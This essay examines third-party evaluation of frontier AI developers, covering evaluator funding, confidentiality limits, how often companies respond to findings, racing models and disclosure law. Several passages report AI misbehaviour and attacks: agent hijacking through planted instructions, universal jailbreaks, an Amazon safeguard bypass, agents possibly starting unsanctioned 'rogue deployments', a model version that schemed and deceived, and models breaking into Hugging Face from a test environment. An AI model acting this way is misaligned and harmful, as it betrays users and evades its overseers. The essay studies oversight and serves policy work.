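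AI evaluators handle money from developers differently. METR relies on donations and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it makes significant use of free access to the companies' models, which a developer could withdraw after a dispute.

Apollo Research asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result, accepts no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular finding, but a dissatisfied developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

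METR and Apollo are two of the four assessors that OpenAI named in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The third, Transluce, is a nonprofit research lab that isn't taking payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI provides it with computing power, equipment and office space. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

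Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could help start. This would resemble the central fund in Gujarat. But the Forum is the developers' association, so someone else would have to control the fund's decisions. Developers could also keep choosing lenient evaluators unless the fund assigned evaluators to them.

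Assigning evaluators at random would be hard at first because so few organisations can do the work. A developer also has a legitimate reason to vet people who will see its secrets. Still, a government could keep a list of qualified organisations and draw one at random, and the developer could then check the people it sends for security risks.

Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined only after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been close-knit and that former employees of leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

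Beth Barnes, METR's founder, says the organisation needs people with current knowledge of frontier safety research, so it has to compete with developers for staff. Hiring someone from a developer can help an evaluator spot a missing test. The greater risk to honesty comes when evaluators hope to work for a developer later. In a 2016 study of credit-rating agencies, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that analysts rated companies that later hired them more favourably than other agencies rated the same companies. OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors include disclosure of conflicts and waiting periods between jobs, which are meant to limit this risk.

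### What evaluators can see and publish

An evaluator might discover that a developer has cut testing short but be unable to tell anyone. Suppose it discovers half of all such cases, but the developer's confidentiality terms allow it to report only 60 percent of those. Customers, rivals and regulators would then learn of 30 percent of all cases, which is just below the threshold in the race example.

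METR wrote its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) under an unusually open arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. None had the right to approve the final report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

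METR openly described weaknesses in the arrangement. A company could have withdrawn without the public knowing before it approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could also remove such information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR objected to relatively few removals in order to preserve good working relationships. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that mattered little to its main findings, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

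Silent withdrawal weakens the argument that buyers will treat a missing report as a bad sign, because buyers can't become suspicious of a company if they don't know it took part. The lack of comparisons also makes the report less useful to a developer that wants to know whether a particular rival has matched its own testing. METR may have had to accept these terms to get four competitors to participate, and it wants clearer disclosure standards for later assessments.

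In September 2026 OpenAI set out its principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. Assessors would judge whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff followed its conditions. If a safety case requires a test before release, an assessor with access to the records can find out whether anyone ran it.

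OpenAI's agreements two months later limit what assessors can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers, like Mowshowitz, thought the programme fell short of the company's promise. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, with access to a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. A developer that selects the tests an evaluator examines could leave out the ones it skipped, so the calculation based on a random sample would no longer apply. Transluce has some protection because it can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

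The agreements also restrict what assessors can publish. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees, such as an engineer saying that a team skipped a test, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will also give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's executives can't keep the findings to themselves.

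OpenAI's September principles also give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly do the same with software flaws, because criminals could exploit a flaw that the company hasn't fixed. But the delay can reduce the penalty for careless testing. A developer could release a model early, let the evaluator find its faults, and fix them before customers or rivals heard about them. In a repeated game between developers, waiting three months to publish has the same effect as detecting the cheating three months later.

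The security argument justifies a longer delay for some findings than for others. An attacker can exploit an unfixed weakness in a safeguard, but usually gains little from learning that a developer skipped an agreed test. An evaluator could report the skipped test immediately and withhold the technical details of any weakness until the developer fixes it.

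## Do developers act on what evaluators find?

An evaluator that catches a developer cutting testing short changes the developer's incentives only if being caught costs it something. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected loss has to be at least 2 to cancel the gain from cutting. With *d* for the detection rate and *L* for what a developer loses when an evaluator catches it, that means

*d* × *L* ≥ 2.

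Even if an evaluator catches 95 percent of cases, the loss from being caught must be about 2.1 to deter a developer from cutting testing. If being caught leads only to an awkward headline and a loss of 0.5, the developer still gains 1.5 by cutting, even when the evaluator catches every case. Repairing the product also costs something, but a quick repair may cost far less than the testing the developer skipped.

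### How often companies respond in public

In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. The paper examines what followed several years of evaluations. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identifies 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

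Many of these findings gave a company nothing to fix, so Casper and colleagues kept only adverse findings that were based on empirical evidence and concerned an identifiable model or developer. The problem also had to count as a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, of which 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

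They then searched for a public response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company had taken a specific step in proportion to the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86.0 percent. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

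If these rates applied to developers that cut testing short, even perfect detection would be a weak deterrent. Suppose an evaluator catches every such developer, but only 14 percent of them suffer any loss. The loss would then have to be more than 14 to make testing worthwhile, well above the 8 that a developer earns when it alone cuts testing. If only binding action caused a loss, and it followed one finding in 211, the loss would have to be 422. The comparison is loose, because a thoroughly tested model can still have a serious flaw, and a company that fixes a flaw has not necessarily suffered a loss.

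Companies may also have acted on some of the problems in the 86 percent. A company may fix a flaw quietly because describing the fix would help attackers, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the people who prompted it. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, the share of findings with some response would rise from 14 to 57 percent. The count also leaves out problems that developers fixed in advance because they expected evaluators to look. Casper and colleagues did not measure whether evaluation led companies to test for longer or delay a release, which matters most for the competitive penalty.

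Still, a private fix does less than a public one to ease competitive pressure. It protects users, but customers can't reward a fix they don't know about, and it doesn't reassure rivals.

### What other inspectors can demand

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond more consistently if there were formal procedures, like those in other industries, for giving evaluators access, answering their findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up.

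The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States but can't order anyone to change anything. However, the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer the Board's recommendations to the Secretary in writing within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal. The Board also publishes the status of its recommendations, so a refusal is easy to find. The FDA has more power over drug makers. It normally asks a company that receives a warning letter to explain within 15 working days how it will correct the violations, and it can inspect the factory again.

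Banking is a useful comparison for the Belfer figures. American bank examiners can require a bank to fix a problem and follow up until it does, but their reports are confidential. A researcher who counted only public responses would find few responses from banks too, even though banks have to respond.

AI evaluators could adopt part of the transport procedure without any new law. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators publish recommendations and developers answer them publicly. They favour detailed reports because readers who see the evidence can better judge whether the developer's proposed actions are adequate. Short summaries can also delay publication, since evaluators and developers may argue over which findings to include.

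### Fixes after government testing

Many of the best-documented fixes followed tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. MLex (2025) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed vulnerabilities that the two bodies found in testing before and after release.

One of the fixes was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it, using ChatGPT Agent itself to help find them. According to OpenAI, the team combined ordinary software flaws with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. The combined attack got past several layers of protection and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed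 the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Most findings in the Belfer study received no response like this one, which was specific and public and credited the evaluator. The repair made the product safer, but it took only one day. A delay that short barely sets a developer back against its competitors, so careless testing remained almost as profitable.

UK AISI has worked with OpenAI over longer periods. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's own account, says that the institute began testing safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. It ran tests about once a week, using tools that OpenAI doesn't offer the public. OpenAI released both products that summer, so it could use the early results before launch.

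Evaluators sometimes find new flaws faster than a developer can remove the underlying weakness. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a way to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards across a wide range of requests, known as a "universal jailbreak". It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. According to the security company Penligent, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the next model, GPT-5.6, launched, and expected to find more after OpenAI had dealt with the attacks reported before release.

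OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the testing of the model's safeguards as more intensive than for any earlier release. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for about 29 days. It may have tested more because of the outside findings, because the model was better at hacking, or both.

An evaluator once advised a developer not to release a model. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it often schemed and deceived, and recommended against using it even inside the company. Anthropic blamed much of the behaviour on a fault in that version, corrected the fault, and released a later version. Outsiders can't tell whether Apollo's advice delayed the launch, since Anthropic might have corrected the fault anyway.

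The time developers allow for testing limits what they can do about a worrying result. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of tests. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. If they suggest a problem, specialists spend another week or two examining it by hand, and a serious concern leads to several weeks of work by experts. A developer that allows two weeks for testing may therefore get its first warning just before the launch date. It then has to postpone the launch or release the model before anyone knows how serious the problem is. UK AISI can't make the developer wait, and it considers the science too immature for its tests to certify that a system is safe.

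### A model withdrawn after three days

In June 2026, an outside finding led to the withdrawal of a leading model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

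Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It also points out that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit.

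The company nevertheless changed its product by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, so customers bore some of the burden of the fix.

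Losing a flagship product for 19 days is a much heavier consequence than a critical report. However, the finding came from Amazon, which is not an independent evaluator in the usual sense because it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The loss also resulted from a government order, without which Anthropic would probably have treated the reported flaw as minor and kept the model on sale.

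### A limited launch for OpenAI

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the shutdown. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the government's request for the limited release as part of a wider effort to vet models for hacking risks, so the request may not have followed from any particular test result. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users. It published the full system card on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

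Some observers thought the two companies had been treated unevenly. The news site Forkast pointed out that GPT-5.6 went on general release although UK AISI's findings suggested that its jailbreaks might be more severe than the one that had stopped Fable 5. President Trump's June executive order set up voluntary government vetting for up to 30 days before release, which could have made such decisions more consistent. The administration finalised the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

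### Penalties that also fall on careful developers

Uneven consequences weaken the incentive to test, because a careful developer may suffer them too. Let *t* be the probability that a developer that tests thoroughly is penalised anyway, for example over a minor flaw. Its expected loss is *t* × *L*, while a developer that cuts testing loses *d* × *L*. Testing is at least as good only when

(*d* − *t*) × *L* ≥ 2.

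| Chance that a cutter is penalised | Chance that a thorough tester is penalised | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 4 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 50% | 40% | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | No loss is large enough |

If Anthropic's account of Fable 5 is right, the government imposed a heavy loss on a developer that had tested its safeguards extensively, over a weakness that competing products shared. Rivals would learn that testing offers little protection from a shutdown. If the government was right that the bypass was dangerous, the episode would give rivals a reason to test their safeguards more thoroughly.

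Anthropic has started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft's four criteria are how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale could help governments avoid shutting down a model over a minor flaw. But the severity of a flaw doesn't reliably show how carefully the developer tested, so a regulator that wanted to penalise careless testing would also have to examine the testing itself.

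Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to assign technical staff to help with the tests. Finding the next flaw before launch would spare customers a sudden shutdown, but the developer might have to delay the release.

### Delays that companies attribute to themselves

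Anthropic has since postponed releases without being ordered to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. The company had also restricted employees' use of one model while continuing to test it and strengthening its monitoring.

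These are the longer tests and later releases that supporters of evaluation hope for, but Amodei attributed them to the company's own assessment. Evaluators were already embedded at Anthropic, and their presence may have made staff look harder for problems or take them more seriously. To find out, someone would need to compare the release dates planned before and after the evaluators reported, and check which findings managers had seen when they changed the date.

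## Does publishing results calm rivals or discourage testing?

Publishing a report that a developer has tested thoroughly can reassure a competitor that would test if it knew others were testing. But the same report may reveal that the developer's model is well ahead, and a competitor that learns it is losing may hurry. A duty to publish results can also discourage testing, because a developer can avoid publishing bad results by not looking for problems.

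### When knowing the score makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives a mathematical reason to worry about well-informed rivals. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

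A team's payoff is 1 if its project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". When it is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability usually decides the race, and skipping precautions makes little difference to who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. A team that lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent, but if it won, its project would succeed only 90 percent of the time. Its payoff would therefore fall from 0.50 to 0.49.

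If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability. A strong team is fairly careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes more risk. The stronger team wins, and the average risk of disaster is 33 percent.

If everyone knows every capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose it is ahead by 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.1, and a small chance of success is better than losing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.5. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. For *n* teams, and *µ* at least as large as *e*, the average risk of disaster is

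1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ).

In the example this is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42 percent. Other values of *e* and *µ* give different results.

| Enmity (*e*) | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

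Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information means more danger, but they note an exception, shown in the last row. When enmity is 0.5, a leader that can see it is ahead by at least 0.5 takes full precautions, while a team that knows only its own capability never does. In this case, publishing everyone's capabilities lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent.

Developers today already know a good deal about their own models, so publishing results would mostly inform them about their rivals' capabilities, moving them from the fourth column to the fifth. That changes the risk only slightly in most rows, and almost not at all with five teams. If *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2, five teams face a 67 percent risk whether or not they know their rivals' capabilities.

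In the model, the larger increase comes when teams learn their own capabilities, so even a confidential evaluation would seem harmful. But the model omits the main purpose of a safety test, which is to find dangers the developer can fix.

Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise by all the developers to donate part of any enormous profit. If the developers pledged half and valued the donations as highly as their own win, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. With two teams, public capabilities and *µ* at 2, this would reduce the risk from 42 to 23 percent. They found that developers would rarely want to withdraw from such a promise after learning one another's capabilities, so publication need not undermine an agreement.

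### When rivals can respond to what they see

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) view transparency more favourably in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than a racing firm advances. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold.

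Suppose, using invented rates, that racing raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, which advances half as fast as a racing firm, it grows by 5 percent. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, so the firms prefer it if the risk of disaster is below 5 percent a year.

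A firm gives up more by slowing down if its rival never does, because the firm loses 10 points of growth and its rival loses none. Even then, slowing down is worthwhile if the yearly risk is above 10 percent, at least for a firm in the lead.

| Yearly risk of disaster when racing | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5–10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

Both cutoffs halve if safety advances three-quarters as fast as a racing firm instead of half as fast. These results apply to firms that start level with each other and at the safety threshold. If safety is already far behind, the leader may keep racing anyway.

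Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two evenly matched firms would each earn about 16 percent more by pacing forever than by racing forever. But a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5 percent less if it slows down for a while and its rival doesn't. Assurance that the rival will also slow down is therefore valuable.

Below the lower cutoff, assurance doesn't help, because both firms prefer to race even when each can see everything the other does. As in Han and colleagues' race model, the firms don't take any harm to the public into account.

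Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Suppose the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Their formula then implies that pacing survives a yearly risk of 6 percent only if firms can hide their progress for no more than 10 or 11 months. The limit rises to about 32 months at a yearly risk of 7.5 percent. Above 10 percent, pacing can survive no matter how long firms can hide their progress.

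They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking work inside the company. The need for such an evaluator may be greater than their model implies. In the model, a hidden system creates no danger until the firm deploys it, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a related paper by the same economists, shows that faster reporting can sometimes prolong a race. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If a firm would quickly learn that its rival had stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, so both may wait and keep racing. This happens only when the firms trust each other moderately, and even faster reporting makes an early stop stable again. When trust is very low, the firms race until disaster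 strikes, however fast the reporting is.

Executives have described the same hesitation. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Which results to share with rivals

Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Fudenberg and Koh mainly because the firms in their models can do different things with the information. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once. They learn from publication how close the race is, but by then nobody can make a promise, punish a cheater or slow down in return. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so a firm that wants to speed up has to consider how its rival will react on finding out.

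The two models also differ in what the information is about. In Armstrong's model, it is about capability, which depends on luck and which no team can agree to change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability results from each firm's own speed, so a sudden rise is evidence of cheating. Neither model covers a report about testing itself, which is the kind of information that matters in the running example.

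| What an evaluator reports | Likely effect on rivals |
|---|---|
| How capable each developer's model is | In a one-time race between hostile rivals, leaders with a narrow lead take fewer precautions |
| Whether a developer is speeding up | At middling risk, rivals can keep to an agreed pace |
| Whether a developer ran the agreed tests | In a stag hunt, rivals have reason to test too |

An evaluator can therefore calm a rival by reporting that a developer ran the agreed tests and passed, without publishing the model's scores. This is harder if the developers have agreed on a pace, because someone then has to measure capability. The evaluator could still keep the measurements confidential and report only whether each developer is within the limit. But customers would then learn less, and voluntary testing is rewarded because customers are willing to pay for safety.

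The evidence from people is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency and monitoring because their players tended to match an unsafe rival. But falling behind may also encourage risk-taking, so a report that shows both good behaviour and a large lead could lead a rival to act more safely or to take more risks. Their experiment didn't test the effect of hiding the score.

### What a safety warning gives away

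A report can reveal progress even if it gives no scores. For example, when a developer announces that its model can find serious software flaws, rivals learn that such a model exists. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a laboratory that has found a danger and is deciding whether to publish the evidence. Publishing lets others protect themselves and makes a rival more cautious about the danger, but it also makes the rival more worried about falling behind.

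Suppose 60 percent of such findings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that it faces an advanced one. If every finding were published automatically, the rival would always speed up. When laboratories can choose, the advanced ones stay silent more often because they have more to lose, so a warning is weaker evidence of a lead. With one set of hypothetical losses, ordinary laboratories publish 15 percent of their findings and advanced ones publish 10 percent. Half of all warnings then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up after a quarter of all warnings.

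Now suppose a subsidy doubles what a laboratory gains by publishing. Both kinds of laboratory publish twice as many warnings, and the rival speeds up after half of them instead of a quarter, so it speeds up four times as often. An observer who looked only at the published warnings would miss this, because half of them would still come from advanced laboratories.

In Ding's analysis, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even though some of them speed up the rival, if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it. This is because the laboratory wouldn't go to the trouble of issuing a warning that made it less safe. A subsidy removes this protection, since a laboratory might then warn for the money. Using a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings can make the rival much less likely to speed up after each public warning.

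Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic said the unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and the company helped defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of restricted access to hacking tools. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published benchmark results, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

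The evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress elsewhere is clearer. The company says it started a special effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring developers to publish their safety results could leave customers less informed by discouraging testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

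Suppose a product is worth 10 to buyers if it is safe and 2 if it is not. It is safe with probability 0.7, and neither the developer nor the buyers know which it is until somebody tests it. If disclosure is voluntary and buyers assume that a silent developer has bad results, as in the unravelling argument, an untested product sells for 2. A developer that tests has a 0.7 chance of good news, which it publishes to get 10, and a 0.3 chance of bad news, after which it gets 2. Its average income is

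0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

Testing therefore raises its income by 5.6, and it will pay up to that much for a test.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to publish any result it has, and buyers trust that it complies. If it publishes nothing, buyers conclude that it hasn't tested. They no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result, so they offer the average value, 7.6. Testing would also bring in 7.6 on average, before subtracting the cost of the test, so the developer skips any test that costs money.

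| | Income without a test | Average income with a test | Most the developer would pay for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure, suspicious buyers | 2 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 |

Under voluntary disclosure, the result depends on what buyers infer from a missing report. If they assumed that silent developers simply hadn't tested, they would pay 7.6 for a product without a report. A developer that tested could then publish a good result and sell for 10, or withhold a bad one and still sell for 7.6. With a 0.7 chance of a good result, testing would raise its average income by 0.7 × 2.4, or 1.68, so it would run only tests that cost less than that.

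In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) study a market between these extremes. Testing costs some firms more than others, so some silent firms have bad results and others haven't tested. Buyers can't tell them apart, so firms can hide bad results. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything that firms know, but more firms test when disclosure is voluntary. Either rule can be better overall, depending on the costs and on how buyers respond.

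### When less testing is acceptable

Less testing is not always a loss. In the example, an unsafe product is still worth 2, so if it costs almost nothing to supply, buyers will use it whatever the test result. A developer under voluntary disclosure might then spend 5 on a test that changes only the price. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation for this reason, and that sellers should have to disclose.

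Under mandatory disclosure, sellers also still have a reason to run tests that lead to improvements. Suppose a developer can repair an unsafe product for 3, which raises its value from 2 to 10. A test has a 0.3 chance of leading to a net gain of 5, so it is worth 1.5 on average. The developer's average income rises by the same amount, from 7.6 to 9.1, so it will test whenever the test costs less than 1.5. That is the right decision for the developer and its customers together.

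That reasoning fails if unsafe products hurt people who never bought them. If each unsafe product also caused 20 in damage to these people, finding and repairing it would save 25 instead of 5. The test would be worth 7.5 to society but still only 1.5 to the developer. The worst risks of AI are of this kind, so Shavell's conclusion is little reassurance when a developer decides not to look for them.

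Shavell also assumed that the seller initially knows no more than the buyer. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops that assumption. In its example, a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that water beneath it may damage the foundations. If the homeowner has to disclose a surveyor's report, they may find it easiest not to hire a surveyor and to sell the house alongside others whose owners had no such suspicion.

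A developer's engineers may have similar suspicions about a model. Suppose they privately think it has only a 0.4 chance of being safe, while buyers still assume 0.7. If the model isn't repaired, testing it would bring in 5.2 on average, compared with 7.6 for selling it untested, so the developer would lose 2.4 by testing even if the test were free. A duty to publish results therefore gives the developers that most need tests the strongest reason to avoid them.

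### Tests that a developer cannot refuse

If an outside evaluator tests the product whether or not the developer agrees, the developer can no longer choose to leave it untested. The product sells for 10 or 2 depending on the result. A developer with average prospects still expects to earn 7.6 before the cost of the evaluation, and if its rivals face the same test, none of them gains by avoiding it. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about regulation, arguing that a duty to disclose would not discourage firms from investigating if a government could perfectly control how much they investigate.

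In practice, regulators know less than that. Polinsky and Shavell cite an American rule that made manufacturers test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Another rule required a 30-minute fire test for mattresses, but no test of whether the smoke was poisonous. A firm could obey both rules without learning about the dangers they left out. An AI evaluator therefore needs freedom to choose its own tests and enough access to run them. OpenAI can still refuse a particular test under its current agreements with assessors.

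If an independent fund pays for the test and the delay is short, a developer that is confident in its product has little reason to refuse. Buyers can then treat a refusal as bad news, provided the evaluator publishes the developer's name and what it refused. This restores some of the suspicion that made testing worthwhile under voluntary disclosure.

An evaluator inside the company can also check whether the developer has hidden a test. A duty to disclose depends on somebody being able to find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell note that governments can compel testimony under oath, while private auditors may be unable to confirm that a firm has no results. An auditor with access to an AI company's computing logs would be better able to check this than the auditors they had in mind, although the company could still hide some work.

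### Liability for what a developer knew

Liability can also discourage developers from testing. If a developer is liable only for dangers it knew about, a test that finds a danger can later be used as evidence against it in court. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There Are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, notes that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by revealing what it learns or by not learning it.

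Suppose a developer expects to pay strangers 3 in damages if it sells a product it knows to be unsafe, and nothing if it never tested. Under mandatory disclosure, testing and then selling the product regardless of the result now brings in an average of 7.6 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.7, compared with 7.6 without testing. The developer would therefore refuse even a free test unless the result could help it avoid the harm.

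Strict liability removes this advantage by making a developer pay for the harm its product does, whether or not it knew of the danger. An untested product would then cost the developer the same 0.9 in expected damages, so both choices would bring in 6.7. If a repair costing 3 also prevents the damages, testing raises the average to 9.1 before the cost of the test, which gives the developer more reason to test than it had without liability.

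Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, it also doesn't matter whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary when the people harmed are customers, because customers who will be fully compensated don't need to know how risky a product is. That doesn't hold for a disaster that kills people or costs more than the developer can pay.

Negligence law, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, helps less in their analysis, which considers carelessness in making a product but not in failing to investigate it. Firms take the required care and avoid liability, so the law doesn't change their incentives to test. A court could instead hold a developer liable for dangers that a competent test would have revealed. To decide what counts as a competent test, it could draw on the methods that outside evaluators publish and use on rival products.

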